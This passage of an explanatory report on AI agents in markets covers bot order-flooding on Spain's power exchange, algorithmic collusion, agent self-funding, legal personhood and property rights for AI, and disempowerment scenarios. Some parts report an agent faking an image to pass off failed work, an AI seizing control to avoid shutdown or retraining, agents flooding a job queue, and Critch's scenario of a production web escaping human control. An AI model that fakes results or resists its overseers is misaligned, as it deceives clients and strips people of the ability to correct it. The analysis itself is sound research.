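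This comparison favours the language model, because its prompt contained the new utility prices and the random bidders drew from the new range. The learning rule was still tuned to its old prices, and 16.5 cents was now less than the utility paid for surplus power. A rule that had learned to bid 65% of the way between the two utility prices would have moved to 23.5 cents without retraining. The mixed test also compares average results by method, so it doesn't show whether mixing the traders stopped the price from rising.

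### How bots jammed Spain's electricity exchange

In 2022 electricity was much cheaper in Spain than in France, and Spanish sellers competed to export it. Trading in the next day's power opened at 15:10. The exchange, OMIE, suspended orders for this power during an evening auction and restored them at about 22:00 in the order they had arrived. Extra capacity on the line to France often became available then, and whoever was first in the queue could sell at the high French price, so sellers raced to be first at 15:10.

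OMIE's computers had to check each message before its orders could enter the market. Some firms' bots exploited this by filling the processing queue, just before trading opened at 15:10, with orders that the exchange was bound to reject. When trading opened, one of the bot's valid orders was near the front of the queue, and competitors' orders were behind the invalid ones. In December 2022, OMIE recorded more than 20,000 messages in five minutes, only one of them valid. This is a form of "quote stuffing", which ACER's *REMIT breaches* (2024) describes as entering masses of orders to slow down or confuse other traders, or to hide one's own strategy.

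Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, fined three firms for such tactics in 2024. According to ACER's latest account, the decisions can be appealed.

| Firm | Estimated gain | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro Energía | About €6 million | €1.08 million |
| Gesternova | €6.83 million | €6 million |
| Axpo Iberia | More than €0.3 million | €1.5 million |

If the estimates are right, two of the three firms gained more than they paid in fines. The legal cap of 10% of a firm's turnover limited Neuro Energía's fine, and the firm also got a 20% discount for paying early. The €6 million cap for this class of offence limited Gesternova's fine.

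The gains are uncertain, however. CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Gesternova S.A* (2024) measures them as the amount by which Gesternova's export sales beat the average day-ahead price, but the firm might have made some of those sales without jamming the queue.

Both larger firms defended their conduct. Gesternova argued that it had followed the rules, wanted its orders to trade, and was only taking advantage of a price difference while other firms clogged the system. Axpo said that it had sent messages too quickly on only two days, in response to competitors. But CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Axpo Iberia S.L* (2024) records 20,480 sell orders over three months, of which the exchange rejected 89%. Axpo itself cancelled more than half of the rest, and the regulator concluded that it had meant to trade on only 4.9% of the orders.

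Neuro Energía managed power purchases for smaller suppliers and held the digital certificates that let it access the exchange in their names. CNMC (2024) found that it had used the certificates of 34 participants together in 125 trading sessions. About 20 seconds before trading opened, it sent a mass of pointless buy orders from these participants' accounts, then placed the real sell orders among them or directly behind. It kept half of the revenue.

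None of the other firms knew about the scheme, and five had not given Neuro Energía permission to use their certificates in this market. The regulator dropped its case against all 34. An exchange can therefore know who owns each account and still not know who is trading through it.

### How the exchange changed its rules

OMIE's first countermeasure backfired. From October 2022 it required a minimum time between messages from the same participant and rejected any that came too soon. But rejecting a message takes processing time, so bots could use these invalid messages to fill the queue. The limit also applied to each participant separately, which helped anyone who controlled several accounts. OMIE sent warnings to some of Neuro Energía's clients, but none had individually exceeded the number of breaches allowed per month.

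In September 2022 OMIE asked for a different queue rule, which took effect on 4 March 2023. The new rule restored suspended orders in order of price instead of arrival time, so an early order no longer had priority over a cheaper one.

This removed the reason to race at 15:10 but not the ability to block competitors. According to CNMC, Neuro Energía moved its flood of orders to just before 22:00, so that the system could not process rivals' offers in time. The investigation covers the company's conduct up to 15 March.

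The regulator could not establish any effect on prices in Neuro Energía's case. French buyers would have filled the line anyway, at prices that depended on the price gap between the two countries. The Spanish sellers who would otherwise have made those exports bore the loss. As in the solar simulation, money moved from one group of traders to another, but here through deliberate obstruction.

These bots worked at the first degree of autonomy, and the regulator found that the firms had acted intentionally. An AI agent told to maximise profit might discover the same tactic. The agents that sent 2.4 million requests to Anthropic's job queue produced a similar flood, although nobody had told them to block anyone.

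### More orders for every trade

One way to look for quote stuffing is to compare the number of orders with the number of trades. ACER counts every submission, change and cancellation as an order event. By this measure, the ratio of orders to trades in Europe's continuous intraday electricity markets rose roughly linearly from 2016 to 2025. The ratio for the main Dutch gas contract grew even faster.

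A high ratio of order events to trades can arise without manipulation. Suppose a wind farm offers 15 MWh and its program changes the price 12 times as the forecast changes, until somebody buys. That makes 13 order events for one trade, all of them genuine offers. As more firms automate, the ratio would rise even if nobody manipulated the market.

Some exchanges limit the ratio, but a limit strict enough to stop manipulators can also stop the wind farm from correcting its price. The ratio works better as a reason to investigate than as proof of manipulation. An investigator can check whether the orders could have traded, how often the exchange rejected them, and whether the flood of orders came just before a valuable moment such as 15:10.

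### When many traders make the same mistake

Traders who use the same AI model can cause trouble without colluding or manipulating the market, because they may all make the same errors. Suppose 100 firms each forecast their power needs and typically miss by 10 MWh. If their errors are unrelated, many cancel out, and the total forecast is typically off by 10 × √100 = 100 MWh. If all the firms use one model and make the same 10 MWh error, the total is off by 1,000 MWh.

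Partial overlap is almost as bad. For *n* firms with a typical error *s* and a correlation *r* between any two firms' errors, the typical error of the total is

*s* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)).

With a correlation of only 0.3 between their forecast errors, the 100 firms' combined forecast is typically off by about 554 MWh. They would then all try to buy or sell the difference at once, which could cause a price spike that none of them had forecast.

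Using models from different companies may help less than expected. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared hundreds of language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. The questions did not involve forecasting prices, so the overlap in a real market could be higher or lower. Firms that trade power also have their own data on their plants and customers, which should make their errors less alike.

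A shared software supplier creates another risk. If one company's software bids for several competing batteries, it can learn that they all earn more when none undercuts the others. A single program would be setting all their prices, even if the owners never communicated.

### Entry and variety

High prices attract new sellers, and a single one could sharply lower the price in the solar market. With 11 sellers and 10 buyers, one seller is always left with unsold power worth only 10 cents. That seller gains by asking 17 cents instead of 18, the next one left out asks 16, and the price can fall almost to 10. With 11 buyers and 10 sellers, it would rise towards 20. Real neighbourhoods have too much solar power at noon and too little in the evening, so the simulation's exact balance of supply and demand would be rare.

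Adding sellers lowers prices less when trading programs have learned to punish price cuts. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, two programs captured about 85% of the extra profit a cartel would make. The share fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

Entry is also slow in some markets. Anyone can start selling copies of a public dataset within a day, but a data centre or power station takes years to build. When the power line into the town of Downton is full, the town's only power station can raise its price without any learning.

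Tacit collusion is harder when trading programs differ from one another, because a program that ignores the threat of retaliation will keep undercutting its rivals. Evidence from German petrol stations is consistent with this, since margins rose only where every station used the pricing software. However, an individual owner has little reason to choose a worse model just to add variety.

### Redesigning the auction

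An exchange can make price cuts harder to punish by hiding who made them. If sellers see only an overall price, they may not be able to tell whether a rival cut its price or demand fell. Hiding this information also leaves honest traders with less to plan with.

If the solar market switched to the honest-bidding rule described at the start, which cancels the marginal trade, the households would gain nothing. Buyers would bid 20 cents per kWh and sellers would ask 10. Nine pairs would trade at those prices, and the auctioneer would keep the 10-cent difference. A fixed price of 15 cents would be fairer and simpler, and would leave the programs nothing to bargain over, but no one could tell from it when power is scarce.

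An exchange could deter quote stuffing by charging for each message. Gesternova's estimated gain averaged about €74,000 a day over three months, so the fee would have to be about €3.70 per message to make sending 20,000 messages a day unprofitable. A trader who sends 100 genuine messages a day would then pay €370, which a large firm could afford more easily than a household. It would be better to charge only for rejected or cancelled orders above a generous allowance, provided that all traders under one firm's control shared one allowance.

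### Catching it

Manipulation leaves rejected and cancelled orders, but tacit collusion may leave only high prices, which scarcity could also cause. ACM, the Dutch regulator, is studying whether trading algorithms raise average prices. This is hard to determine because nobody can observe the same market on the same day without the algorithms.

A regulator could instead copy Calvano and colleagues' test. It would run a firm's program in a simulator, make a simulated rival cut its price, and check whether the program punishes the cut by lowering its own price and later returns to the high price. A competitive firm would also match a price cut, so the return to the high price is stronger evidence of collusion. If the program uses a language model, investigators could also read its written reasoning, although the reasons it gives may not be the real cause of its bids.

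Enforcement is slower than the trading. OMIE disabled Gesternova's bot on 16 December 2022, after several warnings and more than two months of the conduct, but the firm could still trade. The fine came in October 2024. Carlos Aguilar Paredes, a member of the panel that decided the case, agreed with the fine but thought it too weak a deterrent on its own. He also wanted Gesternova to compensate the sellers it had displaced and be temporarily banned from the market.

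ACER's *Getting authorised to report REMIT data* (2026) gives 536 possible breaches of the EU's energy-trading rules under review at the end of September 2026, up from 453 six months earlier. These include insider trading and manipulation by people as well as by bots. Fines for breaches across the EU totalled just over €1.2 million in the 12 months to March, less than a fifth of Gesternova's estimated gain.

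## Whether an agent can pay its own way and own its earnings

At the third degree of autonomy, an AI agent has to cover its costs from its own earnings. Few agents have managed this, and the money legally belongs to someone else.

### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its running costs:

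expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts.

Tools are the outside services the agent pays for, hosting covers servers and storage, and the last term is what the agent wastes on errors and retries.

Suppose a task pays $20 if the client accepts the work and nothing otherwise, and each attempt costs the agent $6. The agent breaks even at a success rate of 6/20, or 30%, because ten attempts then cost $60 and three of them earn $20 each. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time could spend up to $18 per attempt without losing money, so a reliable agent can afford a much more expensive model than an unreliable one.

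An agent also needs savings to survive bad luck. At a success rate of 35%, the agent makes an average profit of $1 per attempt. But if it starts with $60 and nobody adds money, it has about a one in four chance of eventually being unable to pay for another attempt. Starting with $240 reduces that chance to less than 1%. An agent that only breaks even on average will eventually run out of money, however much it starts with.

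A lack of sales can limit an agent more than a lack of skill. If the flood-forecasting agent rents one GPU around the clock at $2.40 an hour, it pays $57.60 a day and must sell 1,152 forecasts a day at five cents each to cover the GPU alone. The x402 sellers described earlier had median lifetime revenue of $3.96, enough to rent that GPU for less than two hours.

### What AI shopkeepers have earned

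Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the best-known test of whether an AI agent can run a business at a profit. For about a month, Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, supplied the goods and restocked the shelves.

The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent found suppliers easily but set prices badly. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Customers talked it into discounts, and it gave some goods away. It announced that it would end discount codes but offered them again within days.

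A second phase used newer models and better tools, including one that always showed what the agent had paid for each item. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. Making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was one of the most useful changes. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the first agent.

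People still did much of the work. They delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and approved purchases, because the agent could not make payments directly. They also stopped the two agents from agreeing on a price for onions months in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. If staff spent five hours a week on the shop at $20 an hour, a weekly profit of less than $100 would depend on their free labour. Anthropic does not say whether its profit figures include the cost of running the models.

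Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 for seven vending machines, or about $2,000 each, before costs. Its later shops seem to have done badly. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays an SFGate account of one visit, describes a store with no customers that was losing money fast. At a café in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that on many days the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. On those days the café fails the break-even condition even before paying for coffee, rent or staff.

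Online businesses avoid most of those costs, but they need customers too. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up businesses and run them for profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business that made funeral programmes sold two and lost $503.

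The test lasted just over three days, and its rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. Few human founders would have made a profit under those conditions either. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards and a way to take card payments, so lack of access to money did not hold them back.

### Freelance work

An agent could also take on jobs that clients already pay people to do. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including product designs, floor plans, videos and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

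When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and many papers still cite that figure. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the best score could well be higher now.

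The average project in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is worth $632.60, and the median project is worth $200. An agent that attempted every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them would earn about $100 per attempt, assuming it succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects. That assumption is reasonable because the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The agent would break even if an attempt cost $100 on average. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project in the test, but its average cost could be above or below $100.

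An agent in business would do better than this if it took only the jobs it was good at. Earlier models succeeded mostly at audio work, logos, reports and data retrieval. But to choose the right jobs, an agent has to know when its work is good enough, and AI models judge this poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. An agent that used this judge to plan its budget would expect nearly three times the income it got. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it had failed to model properly.

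The $100 estimate also leaves out finding clients and dealing with their complaints, because the index excludes projects that need direct client contact. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the index and two other tests are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job. Prices would also fall if thousands of agents offered the same service, since each could undercut a human freelancer and still cover its costs.

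### Paying for the model's development

Qu and colleagues' condition covers only running costs, so an agent can be self-funding without helping to repay its model's development cost. Suppose a company spends $500 million developing a model that stays competitive for a year, and 100,000 agents use it. To recover that cost, each agent would have to contribute $5,000 that year on top of its running costs. In the $20 task above, an agent with a 50% success rate makes $4 per attempt, so it would need 1,250 attempts to cover its share.

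An agent that rents a model from its developer may already pay part of the model's development cost through the price of inference. An agent that downloads an open-weight model pays only for the hardware, and the company that trained the model bears the development cost. Such an agent could support itself for as long as its model remained competitive. After that it would need a newer model, and someone would have to fund that model's development before any agent could earn money with it.

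### Whom a program's contract binds

An agent that did make a profit could not own it. The law recognises people and organisations such as companies as legal persons, which can own property, make contracts and go to court. Software is not a legal person, so when it agrees to a deal, the contract binds whoever deployed it.

US law has covered deals between programs for more than 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of acting without review by an individual. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions. If the flood-forecasting firm's agent buys 200 GPU-hours from a seller's program at $3 each, the firm owes $600. The drafters described such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience,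 and left the courts to adapt the definition. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the law can attribute the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

Companies have occasionally tried to blame the software. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer about discounted fares. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected the claim and ordered the airline to pay.

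The law is less clear when an agent makes a deal that its owner never expected. Suppose the forecasting agent orders 20,000 GPU-hours instead of 200, at a cost of $60,000. In 2024 the UN's trade-law commission adopted the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national laws that has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other side can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A seller who knew that the firm had never bought more than 200 GPU-hours might therefore lose the sale.

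When the seller is also a program, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in 2020, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led its software to buy ether for customers at about 250 times the market price. The seller, B2C2, also used a trading program. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake, and B2C2 sued. The court asked what B2C2's programmer had known and found for B2C2, because he had not set out to exploit such an error. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules better than it suits an AI agent, because the person who wrote the agent's instructions may have had no idea that it would make this kind of deal.

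### An agent inside a company

A company can own property, so some legal scholars have asked whether an agent could control a company. Shawn Bayern proposed a way to do this in the mid-2010s. A person would set up a limited liability company, sign an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it without any members. The company would own the money, and the program would decide how to spend it.

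Other scholars, including Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would accept this. Under many state laws, a company dissolves after a set period without members, often 90 days, and a judge could treat the arrangement as an abuse of the statute. Even if courts accepted it, somebody would have to file the company's reports and tax returns. Xu, who wants agents to be independent, concedes that an agent inside a shell company or trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

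Keeping a human owner and letting the agent manage the company is much easier. The owner then receives the profits and can replace the agent, so this is the second degree of autonomy with limited liability added. Andon Labs' businesses work similarly. Its AI managers interview and choose staff, but those at the San Francisco store are legally employees of Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026).

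The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features such as rivers. These laws do not stop a company from following an AI agent's decisions, because the company is the legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

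### Holding a key without owning the money

Software can generate a wallet key without anyone's approval, as Xu points out, but a key gives only control of the money, not ownership. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. He held the keys to most of it for more than five years but never owned it. US investigators found the keys in 2022 and seized about 94,000 bitcoin, which a court later ordered returned to the exchange.

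Control of a digital token has some legal effect. In many US states, an innocent buyer who gains control of a token can keep it even if it had been stolen. But the buyer has to be a person or an organisation, so an agent cannot benefit from the rule in its own right.

The difference between control and title matters most when the agent's owner goes bankrupt or dies. Suppose the forecasting agent has saved $5,000 from its sales and the firm that deployed it goes bankrupt. The firm's creditors can claim the $5,000, even if the agent set it aside for next month's computing. If the owner is a person who dies, the money goes to the heirs. A court may struggle to collect the money if only the agent has the key, but it can seize the server that holds the key or order the owner to hand the key over. Circle, which issues USDC, can also freeze the tokens at any address.

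### The case for property rights

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that capable AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, mainly for the sake of human safety. They describe a future where people and AI systems with different goals each have reason to disable the other first. People might shut an AI down or retrain it, and the AI might try to prevent this by seizing control.

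Illustrative payoffs show how trade could change this:

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 3 each | 7 each |
| One side strikes | 5 for the striker, 0 for the other | 5 for the striker, 0 for the other |
| Both sides strike | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by striking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side strikes. With trade, a side that expects the other to hold back gets 7 by doing the same and only 5 by striking. Property and contract rights make the trade possible, because an AI has no reason to work for pay that people can take back at any time.

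Even with these payoffs, a side that expects an attack does better by striking first, so rights help only if each side trusts the other to hold back. In this example, the gains from trade must also be worth more than 2 points to each side, and they could fall below that if AI systems did almost everything better and more cheaply than people. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even a party better at everything gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. This keeps some trade worthwhile but doesn't guarantee that people would earn much from it.

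The argument also assumes that the AI cares about keeping its property. Zhang and Shang's agents competed even for energy that had no use, so an agent's pursuit of profit doesn't show that it would care about losing what it owns.

Giving an agent property rights could also help people it harms, since a court could seize its assets. This would matter most if the agent's owner had disappeared or was not liable.

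### The case against

The most common objection is that rights for AI would let people avoid responsibility. Suppose a firm's trading agent has $10,000 in its own name and causes $500,000 of damage. If the firm is liable, the victims can claim the full amount. If only the agent is liable, they get at most $10,000, and the firm keeps whatever profits it has already taken out. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that companies could use artificial persons as liability shields. They also pointed out that the law has no good way to punish a machine.

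In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most advanced robots should become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. By 2020 Parliament had changed its position and held that AI systems should have no legal personality.

Companies already limit their owners' liability in much the same way, and the law accepts this because it encourages investment. The law also restrains abuse, for example by requiring some businesses to carry insurance and by letting courts hold the owners of a sham company liable. A law that gave agents property could include similar safeguards, but they would be harder to enforce against an agent with no owner because, unlike a company, it has no directors whom a court can question, fine or imprison.

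If agents could own property, it would also be unclear which agent was the owner. If an operator copied an agent that had $10,000, the law would have to decide whether the copies shared the money and whether they were all liable for the original's debts. Ownership would also be unclear if the operator replaced the agent's model but kept its wallet and records. An agent's wealth could also keep growing with no person entitled to spend it.

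AI agents don't need to own property to trade in compute, electricity and data. Under existing law, an agent can buy GPU-hours or river-gauge readings for a principal who owns the money and is responsible for the deal. Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AI systems that could resist their owners. It would justify giving such systems a stake in peaceful trade, but it is a poor reason to give property to a program that buys data for a flood-forecasting firm.

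## Whose purposes a market among machines serves

A market can work as designed and still send most of its electricity and computing time to uses that few people would choose. Prices respond to spending, which depends on who has money as well as on what people want.

### What an efficient market guarantees

Economists call an allocation efficient if nobody can get an outcome they prefer without somebody else getting a worse one. The first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in general form in the early 1950s, gives conditions under which trade leads to such an allocation:

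- No trader is big enough to influence prices.
- Everything that affects anyone's welfare has a price, including clean air.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- Every trader could always use a little more of something.

Trade in electricity, compute and data often breaks the first three. Downton's only power station has no competitor when the line is full, power stations seldom pay the full cost of their pollution, and buyers often can't inspect data in advance.

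Even when all the conditions hold, the result need not be fair. It depends on each trader's endowment, the money and resources they hold before trading starts. If AI agents had all the money and bought all the power, the result would still be efficient, because giving a hospital a megawatt would mean taking it from an agent that wanted it. The theorem applies equally to people, companies and programs with goals of their own.

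Suppose a hospital and a group of machines share a fixed supply of 100 MW. Each spends its whole budget on power in every round, so each buyer's share of the power equals its share of total spending:

hospital's power = 100 MW × hospital's budget ÷ (hospital's budget + machines' budget).

The hospital starts with a budget of 10 and the machines with 90. The machines' budget then grows by 10% a round, while the hospital's stays the same.

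| Round | Machines' budget | Price per MW | Hospital's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 1.00 | 10 MW |
| After 5 | 145 | 1.55 | 6.5 MW |
| After 10 | 233 | 2.43 | 4.1 MW |

Every allocation in the table is efficient and nobody has cheated, yet the hospital has lost more than half of its supply, although its patients need as much power as before. It would need a budget of about 26 to keep 10 MW.

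A real hospital would cut other spending before it switched off an operating theatre, and high prices would encourage companies to build power stations. If the supply also grew by 10% a round, the hospital would get 10.7 MW after ten rounds, slightly more than at the start, though its share would still fall to about 4%. If the machines use their power to design drugs for the hospital's patients, the patients may also be better off with this allocation.

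### Three ways the allocation can drift

An agent may misread its principal. If the hospital tells its agent to lower the average price it pays for power, the agent might move surgery to 3 a.m. along with the laundry, which cuts the bill as instructed but isn't what the hospital wanted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this problem for a whole economy. In its model, agents pursue measurable targets that only approximate what people want, and their wasted effort uses resources that people could have consumed.

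Such waste could go unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that output starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year, while waste starts at 5 and grows by 20%. The amount left for people rises from 95 to 132 in ten years, then falls to 74 by year twenty, even though total output has reached 265. The paper also describes a stable case, in which agents produce enough to cover their own costs and greatly increase human consumption. Unchecked waste can look like output, so it is hard to know which case applies.

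Trade can also harm outsiders even when both agents do what their principals want. Suppose Downton's households and shops use only 45 MW, all of it from Upton at $20 per MWh. A new 10 MW data centre pushes demand past the line's 50 MW limit, so the town's own station starts up and the price rises to $90 for everyone. The households and shops now pay $4,050 an hour instead of $900.

Higher bills like these are compatible with the welfare theorem, because they move money from the town's customers to the local station and the holders of transmission rights. Emissions that nobody is charged for are not compatible with it. If the local station emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh and each tonne does $100 of damage, every MWh does $40 of damage. A one-MWh trade that gains the buyer and seller $15 between them then leaves society $25 worse off.

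Finally, spending power can move away from people, as it did from the hospital. Restrepo (2025) concludes that if AI could do all economically valuable work, labour's share of GDP would approach zero. Wages would approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. They need not fall, but the rest of the economy would grow much faster.

Spending power can also shift between people. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents may negotiate more and more often to get their users the best deals. The small advantages that stronger models gained in Anthropic's market could then add up quickly, and the negotiating would use computing time and power.

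### Companies that trade mainly with one another

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a "production web" of companies that gradually stop needing people:

1. Software learns to do managers' work. Companies that use it make decisions and deals faster, so their competitors have to adopt it too.
2. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from companies outside the group.
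3. They replace their workers, who get generous retirement packages. They also sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm.
4. They stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. When people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on them too much to stop them.
5. The companies use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

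Critch also describes versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, or in which banks automate and keep up. Competition leads to the same outcome in each, so he argues that fixing one company or AI system would not be enough. The companies would still have boards and shareholders, so legally they would be at the second degree of autonomy.

The story is a warning rather than a forecast, and it doesn't fully explain why companies that answer to shareholders would pursue production for its own sake. There is little sign of such a web today. Payment records show almost no chains of trade from one agent to the next, and the large automated markets in electricity and AI chips work at the first degree.

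*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that companies mostly produce what people want because they depend on people's spending, and that people can afford it because companies need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers receive about 60% of GDP as pay. People also influence companies through strikes, boycotts and their choice of jobs. If AI replaced most workers, strikes would lose their force and households would have less to spend. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals.

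Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people are richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy, as with the hospital that has 10.7 MW of a much larger supply. In the absolute case, AI companies bid up the prices of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, as with the hospital that has 4 MW.

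Which case applies depends largely on whether necessities become more plentiful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that even a tiny share of an enormous economy would be a fortune. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) replies that if food stays scarce while other production soars, food prices will rise and a tiny share will buy very little. It cites biofuels, which competed with food for crops during recent famines.

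### Ownership

If wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, and today those are people. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people as a group would therefore keep their share of the economy. An owner can let AI run a company unsupervised and still collect the profits, so competition gives nobody a reason to let AI systems own capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, those wages might fall to the cost of running the systems, because operators could add more so cheaply.

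Davidson accepts that a small group of people would get most of the income. Ownership is already unequal, according to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Companies would probably gain much more value from automation than ordinary houses, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Ownership would therefore protect the hospital only if its patients or a government that funds it owned some of the machines, or if that government taxed the machines' owners.

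Today's owners could also lose their share. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people with the landowning aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began. It lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years, largely because new industries grew much faster than the value of land. Beren argues that if even 1% of new wealth goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share will shrink towards zero. At that rate they would have 37% after 100 rounds, and if newcomers took half each time, they would have 0.1% after ten.

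The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost ground to other people, who could legally own factories. AI agents can't own anything under present law, so most of the wealth that today's owners lost would go to other people, such as the founders of AI companies. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, objects that property rights depend on a state able and willing to enforce them. Beren adds that shareholders already struggle to supervise managers who know more than they do, and would struggle more with AI managers. People could then legally own a company without being able to direct it.

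### Human demand

A steelworks buys electricity to make steel, and a carmaker buys the steel to make cars for people. If every such chain ends with a person, companies that traded only with one another would have no reason to produce anything.

Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates this with an island where ten owners employ 100 workers to catch fish and pick coconuts. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have nothing to spend. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items, although its machines could produce 10,000. The workers are much worse off, but the outcome is the opposite of a production web because production collapses along with human demand.

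Imas thinks output is unlikely to fall in reality. In one of his numerical examples it drops by 48%, but only because labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, people soon have all they want, and owners save most of their income without investing it. In practice, owners would probably find new things to buy or invest in, and governments would respond. Fortune (2026) makes a similar objection to the research firm Citrini's "ghost GDP" scenario, which assumes that lost wages vanish from the economy.

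Investment could, however, keep a production web going without human customers. A company can spend its profits on robots that build data centres, which then run the software for more robots, and all of this counts as output. The owners might allow this because they expect to consume more later, and they can stop it while they control the company. If AI managers controlled the company instead, the investment could continue indefinitely without benefiting anyone. Kulveit also points out that an AI system that owned capital and spent it on its own goals would itself be a consumer. People therefore need to keep control of the capital if demand is to keep coming from humans.

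### Taxes and votes

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a company-like legal form for AI agents, argues that people could still vote and regulate AI. Governments could tax the agents' profits and support people who had lost their jobs. Such taxes might discourage work less than taxes on people do, because AI agents may have no interest in leisure.

A government would first have to be able to tax the profits. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research on how companies avoid corporate income tax by moving profits and intellectual property abroad. Countries that rent AI from foreign owners have a further problem, because the profit leaves as a licence fee. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models this case for the United Kingdom. In the model, when the fees rise with automation, the foreign-owned share of the capital stock rises from about 70%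 towards almost 100%.

Voters would also have to defend their share year after year. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a universal basic income that grows more slowly than their own income. Suppose the basic income started at 10% of capital income and grew by 2% a year, while capital income grew by 10%. After ten years, recipients would get 22% more money than at the start, but their share would have fallen to 4.7% of capital income.

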